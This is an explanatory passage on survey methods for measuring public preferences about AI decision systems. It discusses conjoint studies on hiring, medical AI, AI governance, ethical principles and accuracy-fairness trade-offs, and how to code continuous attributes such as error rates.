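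These results don't prove that applicants value respect. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt whether appeals work in a system that often errs, or may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Respondents may also have treated "Available" as a good mark without working out what the feature would do for them. The opt-out results give some support to this reading. A right to a human evaluation should matter most when the AI would otherwise decide alone, but respondents valued it about as much when a human already made the decision. They did not simply count good marks, however, since they gave an appeal more than twice the weight of an audit.

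### Clinicians and checks on medical AI

Patients also prefer to have a person involved. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, where a booth photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Respondents compared six pairs of such visits.

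A clinician's presence raised the chance of choosing a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Food and Drug Administration approval and Mayo Clinic certification each added 11.1 points, and certification by the local hospital added 7.8. A health system could use these results to decide which checks to tell patients about, but they don't show which checks make the AI safer. They also don't show that patients care less about human involvement than job seekers do, because the clinician in this survey was only "present", while the human in the hiring survey made the decision, and the competing attributes were different too.

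Bracic and colleagues described the AI's performance in words. AI as good as a general practitioner gained 19.1 points over AI that was worse than one, and AI better than a specialist gained 32.5. The 19.1-point gain was almost the same as the effect of a clinician's presence. The 95% interval for the difference was −1.1 to 2.5 points, so the two effects would count as equivalent under the 5-point bound from the hiring survey. But no one can calculate how many extra misdiagnoses patients would accept in return for a clinician, because descriptions such as "better than a specialist" have no numerical value.

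Respondents preferred AI trained on data that represented the American population to AI described without any information about its training data, by 11.9 points. Saying that the data were disproportionately white, male and wealthy had no significant effect compared with giving no information. Respondents may have assumed that the data were unrepresentative when the description didn't mention them. A level such as "no information" or "no explanation" therefore may not be a neutral baseline.

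Surveys differ on how much such features matter compared with performance. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and found that effectiveness ranked as the most important attribute in 17 of 30 applications. But *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 596 people in Singapore, found that responsibility for the decision accounted for 31.5% of the total importance and explainability for 27.7%, both ahead of the quality of the AI's suggestions.

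Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers calculate importance. They usually take the gap in utility between an attribute's best and worst levels and divide it by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. So performance will look more important if a survey's options range from dreadful to excellent than if they range from good to slightly better.

### What counts as an explanation

The hiring survey offered a "meaningful explanation" or none, but explanations also differ in form. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) compares two formats using conjoint surveys. One lists the factors that contributed most to a decision. The other, a counterfactual explanation, gives the changes that would have reversed it. For example, a city could tell a refused claimant that her savings and income counted against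 her, or that she would have qualified with £500 less in savings.

Consumers were generally less keen on counterfactual explanations, which computer scientists often favour, except after bad news such as a refused loan, when a counterfactual tells people what would have got them approved. People also wanted specific details about loan decisions but more general reasons for targeted advertisements, such as an interest in sport rather than a visit to a particular website.

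The 12.8 points for an explanation in the hiring survey are therefore an average over the different explanations job seekers imagined. An employer who sends every rejected applicant the same vague paragraph may not get the benefit. To test this, researchers would have to replace the yes-or-no attribute with one whose levels are types of explanation, which is easy to do in a conjoint survey.

### Safety, innovation and who makes the rules

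Researchers can use the same method to study rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals had three attributes with two levels each:

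- The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other attributes. When one proposal had a safety purpose and the other an innovation purpose, respondents chose safety by a wider margin, roughly 60% to 40%. The 12-point average is smaller because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose, about 43% of the total.

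Respondents in all seven countries leaned towards safety, most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. In China the preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.072), though it was significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights, which adjust the sample to match the population. Only an equivalence test could support the conclusion that Chinese respondents were indifferent.

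Preferences varied more on the attributes with smaller average effects. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, while Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, the effect of a safety purpose was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these advantages, and the effect of government authority was 8.6 points larger.

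A legislator can't use the 12-point gap to work out how much innovation people would give up for a given gain in safety, because the levels describe priorities without amounts. A proposal to strengthen safety might prevent one accident a year or a thousand, and it might delay new products by a month or by ten years. Someone who would accept only a month's delay and someone who would accept ten years could both choose safety every time. Respondents also don't have to accept any sacrifice, since both purposes are improvements and neither proposal mentions a loss.

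To estimate how much of one goal people would give up for another, researchers would have to put quantities in the proposals, such as the number of serious accidents prevented each year and the number of months new products are delayed. The survey supports Lundgren and Tallberg's conclusion that American policy differs in emphasis from what the public prefers, but without such quantities it doesn't support a judgement about how far policy should move.

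### Ethical principles marked as met or unmet

Surveys about ethical principles have a similar difficulty. *AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021), an early example, surveyed 1,099 Germans about AI that looks for tax fraud. Respondents rated eight cards from 1 to 7, each describing a different system. Each card listed seven principles, with a green tick for those the system met and a red cross for those it did not.

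A tick for accountability, which meant that the tax authority took full responsibility for false accusations, raised the rating by an average of 0.80 points. Fairness, privacy and security each added 0.66, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. A tick for "machine autonomy", meaning no human supervision, added 0.32. This is surprising because respondents in the hiring and medical surveys strongly preferred human involvement. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be less biased than a tax official. But some respondents may also have given higher ratings because a green tick implies that a feature is good.

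The average weights also hide a group who seemed to give a system little credit unless it met every principle. About 31% of respondents fell into a cluster that gave one card, evidently the one that met every principle, an average rating of 6.3 and each of the other seven about 2. Kieslich and colleagues describe this group as valuing all the principles equally, and the regression does give each principle a similar weight. But the regression could not detect the all-or-nothing pattern, because it estimated seven weights and a baseline from each person's eight ratings. That left no data to test whether the principles' effects simply add together.

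*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used choices instead of ratings and covered more countries. In the study, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose eleven times between two AI systems, each described by four principles from a list of eleven. Privacy had the largest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability and solidarity came last.

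Every system had four principles, so the weights only compare principles with one another and can't show whether people value ethical AI at all. Solidarity is the reference point, with a weight of zero. If two systems are otherwise equal, people would be expected to choose the one with privacy instead of solidarity about 56% of the time. Even this difference, the largest between any two principles, had a modest effect on the average choice, and the eleven weights together predicted people's answers barely better than chance.

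The averages differed between countries and uses. Avoiding harm mattered more than usual in medicine, and fairness mattered most for bank loans. Chinese respondents gave privacy a weight of 0.076, compared with 0.372 among Australians. The gap between the two countries was proportionally much larger for privacy and avoiding harm than for fairness and transparency. This suggests a real difference in priorities, because less consistent answers from Chinese respondents would have shrunk all their weights by the same proportion.

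Carroll and colleagues also sorted respondents into four groups. The largest, with 47% of the sample, had weights close to zero for every principle except responsibility. The researchers call these people "ethically disengaged" and suggest that they may trust institutions to oversee AI. But respondents who clicked at random, or who couldn't tell the short descriptions apart, would also have weights close to zero.

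Both surveys treat a principle as something a system has or lacks. This suits accountability, because the tax authority either accepts full responsibility for false accusations or doesn't, but it suits accuracy less well. In the German survey, a tick meant that the system "works almost without errors", but a cross could mean anything worse. Suppose a respondent takes 0.1 points off the rating for each false accusation per hundred cases and assumes that a tick means one. If a cross makes her think of 6 false accusations, accuracy will have a weight of 0.5. If it makes her think of 21, the weight will be 2, even though her attitude to errors is the same.

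Fairness has a stricter definition in that survey. A tick meant that the system did not systematically disadvantage any group. A system that wrongly accuses one group slightly more often than another would get a cross, as would one that does so ten times as often. Respondents compared only the complete presence of a principle with its absence, so developers who could narrow the gap by slightly reducing accuracy would learn little from the answers.

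Carroll and colleagues used softer wording, describing systems as "designed to be fair in operation" so that respondents would not think of the AI as having motives. But designers can aim for fairness and still produce a system with a large gap between groups, so the weight respondents gave this attribute reflects the appeal of a stated intention to be fair. When a description left fairness out, respondents also had to guess what that meant. Some may have pictured an unfair system, while others may have assumed that the law required fairness anyway.

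Researchers can use a met-or-unmet attribute for a matter of degree if they state the threshold, for example that no group's rate of wrongful refusals exceeds another's by more than 5 percentage points. The attribute's weight would then show how much people value meeting that threshold, which is useful to a regulator who has already chosen 5 points. If the regulator is still choosing between 2, 5 and 10, respondents need to see all three thresholds.

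## Continuous factors shown as a few levels

A conjoint survey usually has room for only three or four levels of a continuous factor. Suppose a city asks residents to choose between its present caseworkers and an AI system, and varies how many eligible claimants in 100 the AI wrongly refuses. The share of residents who choose the AI is 70% at 10 refusals, 50% at 20, and 40% at 30. The city can cap wrongful refusals at any number, but to advise it on a cap of 15, the researcher has to infer from these three results how residents would respond to error rates the survey didn't show.

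### Separate effects, a line or a curve

Categorical coding treats the three refusal rates as separate categories, like three suppliers, with no order or spacing. The researcher estimates a separate effect for each level. In this example, the estimates show a loss of 20 points between 10 and 20 refusals and another 10 points between 20 and 30. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it gives no estimate for a rate that wasn't shown, such as 15.

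Linear coding treats the rate as a number and fits a single slope. The best straight line through the city's data falls by 1.5 points per extra refusal. It passes through 68%, 53% and 38%, so it is about 3 points too high in the middle and 2 points too low at each end. But it gives the researcher a single weight for each extra refusal, which can be used to calculate an exchange rate.

One compromise is to fit a curve. If x is the number of refusals, the quadratic 100 − 3.5x + 0.05x² passes through all three points. A logarithmic curve has only one slope coefficient, like a line, but assumes that equal proportional changes in x have equal effects. Going from 10 to 20 refusals should then have 1.7 times the effect of going from 20 to 30. In the city's data it has twice the effect, so the logarithm fits better than the line.

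Another option is a line with a bend in it. Bierlaire, in *Choice with multiple alternatives*, gives the formula for a price that has one slope below a chosen value and another above it. For refusals with a bend at 15, it becomes

support = constant + b₁ × min(x, 15) + b₂ × max(x − 15, 0)

This also fits the city's three figures exactly if the slopes are −3 and −1. So does a line that bends at 20, with slopes of −2 and −1. The data can't show where the bend is, or whether there is one.

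These examples use percentages to keep the arithmetic short. Economists usually fit the line or curve to utility instead, and they face the same choice.

### Between the levels and beyond them

The problem matters most when people have a threshold. Suppose that in one city support follows the quadratic and declines smoothly. In another city, support falls by one point for each extra refusal and drops a further ten points as soon as the rate passes 15, perhaps because a newspaper has called anything above 15 a scandal.

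| Wrongful refusals per 100 | Smooth decline | Sudden drop at 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 10 (tested) | 70% | 70% |
| 14 | 61% | 66% |
| 16 | 57% | 54% |
| 20 (tested) | 50% | 50% |
| 30 (tested) | 40% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 20% |

A survey with levels of 10, 20 and 30 refusals would give identical results in both cities, however many people took it. Yet reducing refusals from 16 to 14 would win over 4% of residents in the first city and 12% in the second.

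Each level supplies one average, so k levels supply k numbers. A polynomial of degree k − 1, such as a line for two levels or a quadratic for three, has k coefficients and can match those numbers exactly. The data can't identify anything more complicated. To see why, take the quadratic above and add

c × (x − 10)(x − 20)(x − 30)

This term is zero at every tested level, whatever the value of c. If c is 0.02, predicted support at 15 refusals rises by 7.5 points, while the predictions at the three tested levels don't change. A quadratic also has three coefficients, so it can fit any three levels perfectly, and the perfect fit is no evidence that the curve is right. A straight line has only two coefficients, which leaves one degree of freedom to test the fit.

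Estimating a value between two tested levels is called interpolation, and it is routine in commercial work. An analyst who has tested printers at 10 and 15 pages per minute can simply enter 12, according to *Interpolating between Levels*, a page in Sawtooth Software's manual. Interpolation is fairly safe when people agree on which direction is better. If more refusals never make a system more popular, support at 15 refusals must lie between the 50% and 70% found at the tested levels on either side, whatever the shape of the curve. The straight-line estimate of 60% can then be wrong by at most 10 points, apart from sampling error.

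Extrapolation, or estimating a value outside the tested range, has no such protection. The quadratic in the table implies that half of residents would choose an AI that wrongly refused 50 in 100 claimants, more than would choose one that wrongly refused 30 in 100. Straight lines also fail eventually. In the hiring survey, job seekers chose systems with a 30% error rate 35.7% of the time, and each extra percentage point of error lowered that share by about 1.4 points. If that line continued, the share would reach zero at an error rate of about 55% and then become negative.

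The low end of the range matters more in practice, because developers try to get error rates close to zero. Wang and colleagues tested no error rate below 10%, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about appeals. Even at 10%, there are plenty of mistakes for an appeal to correct. The value of an appeal barely changed between 10% and 30%. Extending that nearly flat line to zero would suggest that applicants want appeals even from a perfect system, which the survey didn't test.

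### How the middle level drops out

The hiring survey had three equally spaced error rates, each appearing in about a third of the profiles. In that common design, the slope of the fitted line depends only on the two end levels. The usual formula for the slope is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)y / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the error rate, x̄ is its mean and y is the average outcome at each rate. With rates of 10, 20 and 30, the mean is 20 and the three deviations from it are −10, 0 and 10. The formula becomes

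slope = (−10 × y₁₀ + 0 × y₂₀ + 10 × y₃₀) / (100 + 0 + 100) = (y₃₀ − y₁₀) / 20

The middle outcome, y₂₀, has a weight of zero, so it moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Over the full range of 20 percentage points, the line changes by exactly y₃₀ − y₁₀, so "the linear effect" is the difference between the best and worst levels. With five equally spaced levels, the weights are proportional to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so the second and fourth levels also affect the slope.

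This does no harm to the estimate of the error rate's own effect in the hiring survey. Job seekers chose systems with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in 64.2%, 49.9% and 35.7% of cases, respectively. The two drops, 14.3 and 14.2 points, are nearly equal, and Wang and colleagues cite them to justify linear coding. But they also used linear coding to study how the value of other features changes with the error rate, and a linear main effect does not guarantee that those changes are linear too.

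Human involvement is a case where they were not.

| Error rate | Advantage of human involvement over AI alone |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.285 |
| 20% | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.239 |

The value of human involvement did not fall between 10% and 20% error, and then fell by 5 percentage points. The linear model gives only the overall change of −0.046 (0.239 − 0.285), which suggests a steady loss of about 2.3 points for every ten points of error. The 95% interval for the overall change runs from −7.1 to −2.1 points. If the single steps have similar margins of error, only the second is distinguishable from zero. An employer whose system wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants would mistakenly conclude from the slope that human involvement had already lost some of its value.

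Even the overall decline depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. The published averages imply that at a 10% error rate, job seekers chose systems with a human about 74% of the time and AI-only systems about 45% of the time. At 30%, the figures were about 44% and 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank, but involving a human multiplied the odds of being chosen by nearly the same factor, about 3.4 at 10% and 3.1 at 30%. This is why the interaction between human involvement and the error rate was not significant in a logit model (p = 0.21). Wang and colleagues therefore do not conclude that a human role loses value as errors rise.

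The derivation also limits their evidence on appeals, because with this coding the equivalence test compared only the 10% and 30% levels. The test would have given the same result if an appeal had been worth 5 points more at 20% than at 10% or 30%. That pattern seems unlikely, since there is no obvious reason for appeals to matter most at the middle error rate, but anyone with the data could check by estimating the appeal's value separately at each level.

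### How much accuracy people would give up for equality

A break-even point is the value of a continuous factor at which respondents are evenly split between two options. It is often more useful to a designer than a slope because it shows where support for a change turns into opposition. An ordinary conjoint survey doesn't provide one. Job seekers chose systems with a 20% error rate almost exactly half the time, but only because 20% was the middle of the three levels. To find a break-even point, researchers have to ask respondents to choose between two fixed kinds of system.

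Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, did this in two studies. Their "equal treatment" algorithm ignores characteristics such as gender and is more accurate overall, but makes more mistakes about a disadvantaged group. Their "equal impact" algorithm reduces the gap between groups but is somewhat less accurate. The labels "more accurate" and "more equal" are easier to remember.

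They use the example of a bank to explain why the two goals conflict. The bank's algorithm approves 83% of the applicants in one group who would repay a loan, but only 60% in another. If the bank lowers the pass mark for everyone, the 60% rises to 80%. But the bank also lends to more people who will default, and the algorithm's overall accuracy falls from 70% to 55%.

In the first study, 1,975 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity, each judged twelve cases about lending, insurance and healthcare, choosing which of the two algorithms an organisation should use. The more accurate one was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the other was 5, 10 or 20 percentage points less accurate. The disadvantaged group was 5%, 10% or 20% more likely to be misclassified. The cases also varied in which group was disadvantaged, how serious the consequences were, how scarce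 the loan or treatment was, and which algorithm was already in use.

Respondents picked the more equal algorithm in 53.5% of cases. The loss of accuracy had the largest effect on this choice. When the more equal algorithm was 5 points less accurate, 65% chose it, compared with 56% at 10 points and 39% at 20. The size of the gap between groups had the second-largest effect, with support rising from 47% to 53% and then 61% as the gap widened. Every other feature of the cases changed support by 4 points or less.

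The break-even loss must lie between 10 and 20 points of accuracy. If support falls in a straight line between those levels, it is

10 + 10 × (56 − 50) / (56 − 39) = 13.5 points

Sampling error adds about a point of uncertainty in each direction. The figure also averages over groups that disagree. Republicans were evenly split when the loss was 5 points and preferred the more accurate algorithm at larger losses, while Democrats still preferred the more equal one at 10 points and favored the more accurate one only at 20.

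Mourali and colleagues were unsure whether people had understood the numbers, since "20% more likely to be misclassified" is hard to picture. In a second study, they described a bank's lending decisions in counts. In one version, "out of each 100 qualified women, 25 are wrongly denied loans", compared with 5 out of each 100 qualified men. The more equal algorithm wrongly denied 15 out of 100 in both groups. Of the 666 people who opened the survey, 594 passed three comprehension questions and finished it. Each participant saw one gap between men and women (4, 10 or 20 points) and made five choices, in which the more equal algorithm was 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points less accurate.

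The researchers left the 20-point loss out of their main analysis because some respondents saw a wrongful denial rate mistyped as 917% instead of 17%. The table compares the remaining results with those of the first study.

| Loss of accuracy | Chose the more equal algorithm, first study | Chose the more equal algorithm, second study |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | not shown | 83% |
| 5 points | 65% | 68% |
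| 10 points | 56% | 38% |
| 15 points | not shown | 15% |
| 20 points | 39% | left out |

In the second study, support crosses 50% between losses of 5 and 10 points. Interpolation gives

5 + 5 × (68 − 50) / (68 − 38) = 8 points

So respondents in one study would give up about 13.5 points of accuracy for equality, and those in the other about 8. Interpolation can't explain the difference, because as long as support only falls as the loss grows, the first break-even point lies between 10 and 20 points and the second between 5 and 10, whatever the shape of the curve.

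The second column of results also looks much steeper than the first, partly because of how the studies were analysed. The first study's figures are shares of all choices. The second study's figures come from a model that gives each respondent a personal leaning towards one algorithm, and they are probabilities for a respondent with an average leaning. If one respondent always picks the more equal algorithm, another never does, and a third's probability of picking it falls from 83% to 15%, the share for all three falls only from 61% to 38%. Personal leanings varied widely in the second study (a variance of 5.97 on the log-odds scale). The shares for its whole sample would be about 71%, 61%, 43% and 27%, by a standard approximation.

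That decline is still steeper than in the first study. The break-even point stays at about 8 because the correction moves every figure towards 50%, which can't change where the curve crosses 50%. The explanation must be some difference between the two studies.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,975, matched to the population | 594, not matched, after comprehension checks |
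| Setting | Lending, insurance and healthcare | Lending |
| Errors | Percentages, direction not stated | Counts of qualified people wrongly denied |
| Accuracy of the more accurate algorithm | 70%, 80% or 90% | 90% |
| What changed from case to case | Everything | Only the loss of accuracy |
| Consequences of accuracy for the bank | Not stressed | Higher accuracy means higher profit |

Several of these differences should have raised the second break-even point, not lowered it. In the first study, support for the more equal algorithm was slightly higher for lending than for healthcare, and slightly higher when the other algorithm was 90% accurate rather than 70%. The second sample also had a larger share of women, who favoured the more equal algorithm in both studies.

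Three other differences could have lowered it. The second survey told respondents that accuracy brings the bank higher profits and then tested them on it. It also asked them to make five choices in which only accuracy changed, which draws attention to accuracy. Finally, respondents could see from the counts that equality meant more wrongful denials for men, rising from 5 to 15 in every 100 qualified men in the version with the widest gap. Respondents in the first study had no way of knowing this. Because Mourali and colleagues changed all these things at once, nobody can tell which mattered. Neither 13.5 nor 8 is clearly the better estimate for the public, because the second study's respondents knew more about what they were choosing but were less representative than the first study's.

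A single break-even point also leaves out the size of the inequality. The second study's coefficients imply that respondents would give up about 4.5 points of accuracy to close a 4-point gap, 8 for a 10-point gap, and 12 for a 20-point gap. A bank could use these figures more directly than the average. They depend on the assumption that the two factors don't interact, which is open to doubt. A model with interactions fitted significantly better (p = 0.001), but only one of its six interaction terms was significant on its own, and the researchers kept the simpler model.

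Mourali and colleagues advise institutions to consider adjusting an algorithm once the difference between groups exceeds "certain thresholds", but their data show no sign of a threshold. In the first study, support for the more equal algorithm rose by 1.2 points for each point of disadvantage between 5% and 10%, and by 0.8 between 10% and 20%. If people tolerated small gaps but objected to large ones, the second figure should be larger. The results for accuracy show no threshold either. Support for the more equal algorithm fell by 1.8 points for each point of accuracy lost between losses of 5 and 10, and by 1.7 between 10 and 20. A threshold could still lie between two tested levels, but the survey gives no reason to expect one.

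### When a straight line is good enough

The accuracy results are among those that a straight line fits well. In the second Mourali study, each point of accuracy lost reduced the log-odds by 0.27 between 2 and 5 points, and by 0.25 in both later steps. A single slope would fit almost as well as the four separate levels, at least for accuracy losses between 2 and 15 points.

For other factors, equal steps change utility by unequal amounts. In Pérez-Troncoso's tutorial example about choosing a medicine, raising the drug's effectiveness from 80% to 90% adds 0.85 to utility, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 3.13. Patients may well see a certain cure as different in kind from a probable one. Similarly, raising the monthly price from €100 to €150 lowers utility by 1.17, but the next €50 increase lowers it by only 0.16.

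Because of these bends, the exchange rates between the two scales differ widely. With categorical coding, the value of ten more points of effectiveness depends on where the patient starts on both scales.

| Improvement in effectiveness | Valued at the €100–150 slope | Valued at the €150–200 slope |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 90% | €36 a month | €261 a month |
| 90% to 100% | €133 a month | €958 a month |

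Linear coding replaces all four figures with €149, and many researchers prefer it for that convenience. *Willingness to Pay for Implementation of an Environmentally Friendly Pharmaceutical Policy*, a Finnish survey, acknowledges that categorical coding is the most flexible choice. It nevertheless treats cost and time as continuous, because two attributes with three levels each would have produced four different prices for the same thing. But if the four prices really differ, €149 is too high for one patient by a factor of four and too low for another by a factor of six. A researcher who finds such differences should report the price for the change under discussion.

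The same problem appears in real data on waiting times. In *Specification of the Utility Function in Discrete Choice Experiments*, van der Pol, Currie and colleagues asked members of the public about waiting lists for hip and knee replacements, then calculated how much longer a patient with given characteristics should be willing to wait. A straight-line model gave much higher estimates than the curved models, which fitted the data better. The calculation divides by the slope for waiting time, so a line that is too shallow at the relevant point overstates how long people are willing to wait.

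Real data can't show which form is right, because nobody knows the respondents' true preferences. Torres, Hanley and Riera (2010), in *How wrong can you be?*, therefore simulated 600 beach visitors with known preferences about water quality, which were linear, slightly curved, strongly curved or stepped. Each visitor made six choices, which they analysed with a line, a quadratic and separate effects for each level. They repeated each combination 1,000 times and compared the estimated value of cleaner water with the true one. The quadratic and the separate effects both did well whatever the true shape. Mistaken assumptions about how people valued money made the errors larger.

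These results favour flexible coding as the default, because allowing for a curve that isn't there loses some precision, whereas fitting a line to a curve gives the wrong answer. Torres and colleagues also tried other numbers of levels. With two levels, all three forms gave the same value, because two levels can show only a single jump. Five levels gave results similar to those from three. This suggests that three levels are enough to estimate the value of one fixed improvement, which was the question they asked, but not that three are enough to find a threshold.

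Health economists have debated the issue for some time. *A closer look at decision and analyst error*, a 2013 article in the journal PharmacoEconomics, argued that analysts should explore more complex, nonlinear forms than was usual in healthcare. Studies now often estimate a separate effect for each level of some factors and a single slope for others. *Patient preferences for ocular hypertension monitoring*, a survey about checks for raised eye pressure, used separate effects for testing every 6, 12 or 18 months but single slopes for risk and cost.

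To check whether a straight line is suitable, Lancsar, Fiebig and Hole (2017), in *Discrete Choice Experiments*, recommend first treating even a continuous factor as categorical and plotting the estimates to see what shape they suggest. They also advise reporting results such as exchange rates under several models instead of choosing one. In *Patient Preferences For Specialty Pharmacy Services*, a Chinese survey, the researchers followed the first recommendation for waiting times of 10, 30, 50 and 70 minutes. The differences in utility between successive times were 0.27, 0.37 and 0.38. The researchers judged these close enough to equal to use a straight line, which also scored better on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

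Using the line was reasonable for comparing a 10-minute wait with a 70-minute one. It would be less safe for a pharmacy deciding whether to cut waits from 30 minutes to 10, because the line overstates the benefit by about a quarter. Whether a line is good enough therefore depends on the decision as well as the data. A researcher can rely on one when the steps look equal on the scale in use, the values under discussion are within the tested range, and there is no legal limit or round number at which opinion might change.

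If any of these conditions fails, the survey needs more levels, placed in the range where the decision will fall. But with six levels instead of three, each appears in half as many profiles, so the margin of error around each level's average grows by about 40%. Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children’s Social Care*, accepts this loss of precision in a plan for a British survey about software that helps social workers screen reports of children at risk. Respondents learn that social workers alone miss 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred and needlessly investigate 10 safe ones. The software prevents 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 of each kind of error, so the survey could locate a sudden change in opinion to within two children per hundred. The top level removes all of these errors, so the analyst can estimate how people judge a perfect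 system without extrapolating.

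## Continuous factors drawn from many values

Even six levels leave gaps, and a researcher may not know where opinion changes. The city's researcher could instead have a computer draw a whole number of wrongful refusals from 0 to 50 at random for each profile. This makes the refusal rate a quasi-continuous attribute. Each resident sees only a few values, but together the residents cover the whole range. In the city where support drops by ten points once refusals pass 15, residents would judge systems with 14 and 16 refusals, so the researcher would have a chance of finding the drop.

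With 51 values, each appears in only about 2% of profiles, so the average for any single value is unreliable and the researcher has to combine the answers for neighbouring values. Local regression (LOESS) estimates support at 20 refusals by fitting a short line to the profiles with, say, 15 to 25 refusals, giving those closest to 20 the most weight. It then does the same for 21. A polynomial uses one formula, such as a quadratic, for the whole range. A spline joins several short polynomials end to end. The line with a bend at 15 refusals was a simple example of a spline.

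These methods work well when neighbouring values get similar answers, which they don't at a threshold. If the researcher averages over five values on either side, a sudden ten-point drop at 15 will look like a steep slope from about 10 to 20. A narrower window would show the drop more sharply but would also show more chance variation.

In *Why Austerity?*, Bansak, Bechtel and Margalit (2021) used this kind of design to study government budgets in Italy and Spain. Each package combined cuts to five areas of spending with increases in three taxes, and each of these eight changes could be any whole percentage from 0% to 30%. That allows about 850 billion packages. Roughly 2,000 people in each country rated twenty packages apiece.

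To estimate the effect of each measure, the researchers sorted its values into six bins. A pension cut of 21–25% reduced support by about 10 percentage points compared with a cut of 0–5%, while a similar cut in public sector jobs made little or no difference. Binning leaves only six levels, but a researcher can move the edges of the bins after the survey, which wouldn't be possible if respondents had seen only six values. To predict support for particular packages, the researchers kept the exact values and used boosted trees, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They estimated that 47% of Italians would support a package like the one Italy had adopted, and that 44% would support one like Greece's.

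### Judges, bank managers and algorithms

Bansak and Paulson (2024) applied the design to algorithms in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*. Their 9,030 American respondents considered decisions about either pretrial detention or bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers, chose one from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. A third of respondents saw only humans, a third saw only algorithms, and the rest saw one of each in every pair.

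Every profile gave three rates:

- the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release, or of borrowers who defaulted
- the false positive rate for white people, meaning the percentage of low-risk white defendants held in jail or low-risk white applicants refused a loan
- the false positive rate for minority defendants or applicants

A computer drew each rate independently from the whole numbers between 10 and 50 for pretrial release, and between 0 and 10 for loans. Bansak and Paulson measured unfairness as the absolute difference between the two false positive rates. They estimated the following effects with a linear regression.

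| One more percentage point of | Effect on choice, pretrial release | Effect on choice, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −0.011 | −0.043 |
| White false positive rate | −0.006 | −0.026 |
| Minority false positive rate | −0.008 | −0.036 |
| Gap between the two false positive rates | −0.002 | −0.008 |

An effect of −0.011 means each extra point of crime lowers the chance of being chosen by 1.1 percentage points. The loan effects are larger, but the loan rates covered a much narrower range.

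Bansak and Paulson conclude that the public cares most about efficiency, which they measure by the crime or default rate and the false positive rates, and least about fairness. The crime rate has the largest single effect, partly because the survey splits false positives into two rows, one for each group. If both groups' false positive rates rise by one point, a decision-maker loses 1.4 percentage points of support, compared with 1.1 for a one-point rise in the crime rate. They acknowledge the split, and add that the label "crime rate" may have made that row seem more important than one labelled "false positive rate".

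The fairness result is easier to interpret because the gap and the false positive rates are on the same scale. In the pretrial survey, removing a 20-point gap is worth 20 × 0.002 = 0.040, and cutting both false positive rates by three points is worth 3 × (0.006 + 0.008) = 0.042. So respondents valued ending a large racial disparity about as much as a small improvement for everyone.

These calculations require linear effects, which the researchers could check for because each attribute had 41 values. They plotted the response to each attribute with local regression and found the curves roughly linear. They also fitted a more flexible polynomial model and measured how much less accurate its predictions became when they shuffled the values of one attribute. The attributes' order of importance was consistent.

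The polynomial models also yield curves of equal preference, which join the combinations of two rates that respondents like equally. The slope at any point on a curve is the exchange rate there. If the effects are linear, the curve is a straight line. In the pretrial survey, respondents would accept ten more points of crime for a cut of about eight points in both false positive rates (0.110/0.014), whatever the starting rates. If the curve bent, the exchange rate would depend on the starting point, as in the medicine example.

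### How much better an algorithm must be

Respondents who compared a human with an algorithm chose the human 53.8% of the time for pretrial release and 52.2% for loans, although the performance values for both were drawn from the same ranges. They penalised each extra point of crime or error about equally for humans and algorithms.

Bansak and Paulson calculate that a majority would choose an algorithm despite this preference if its crime rate were at least 8 points below that of an otherwise identical human. They also report that no advantage in fairness would be enough, because the gap would have to shrink by more than 40 points, and 40 points was the largest difference possible in the survey.

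For a head-to-head choice, both requirements look about twice as high as they should be. The algorithm starts with 46.2% of choices, so it needs 3.8 more points to tie. Each point off its crime rate adds about one point of support, so an advantage of about 4 points should be enough. The published figure of 8 comes from dividing the full difference between human and algorithm, 7.6 points, by the effect of one point of crime. But in a forced choice, any support the algorithm gains comes from the human, so a one-point gain narrows the difference by two. With an 8-point advantage, the algorithm would win by about 54 to 46.

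The correction matters more for fairness. Respondents should favor an algorithm with no gap between groups and an otherwise similar human with a gap of a little over 20 points equally. That gap is large, but the survey included many like it. For loans, an algorithm would need a default rate only about half a point lower than the human's to be equally favored.

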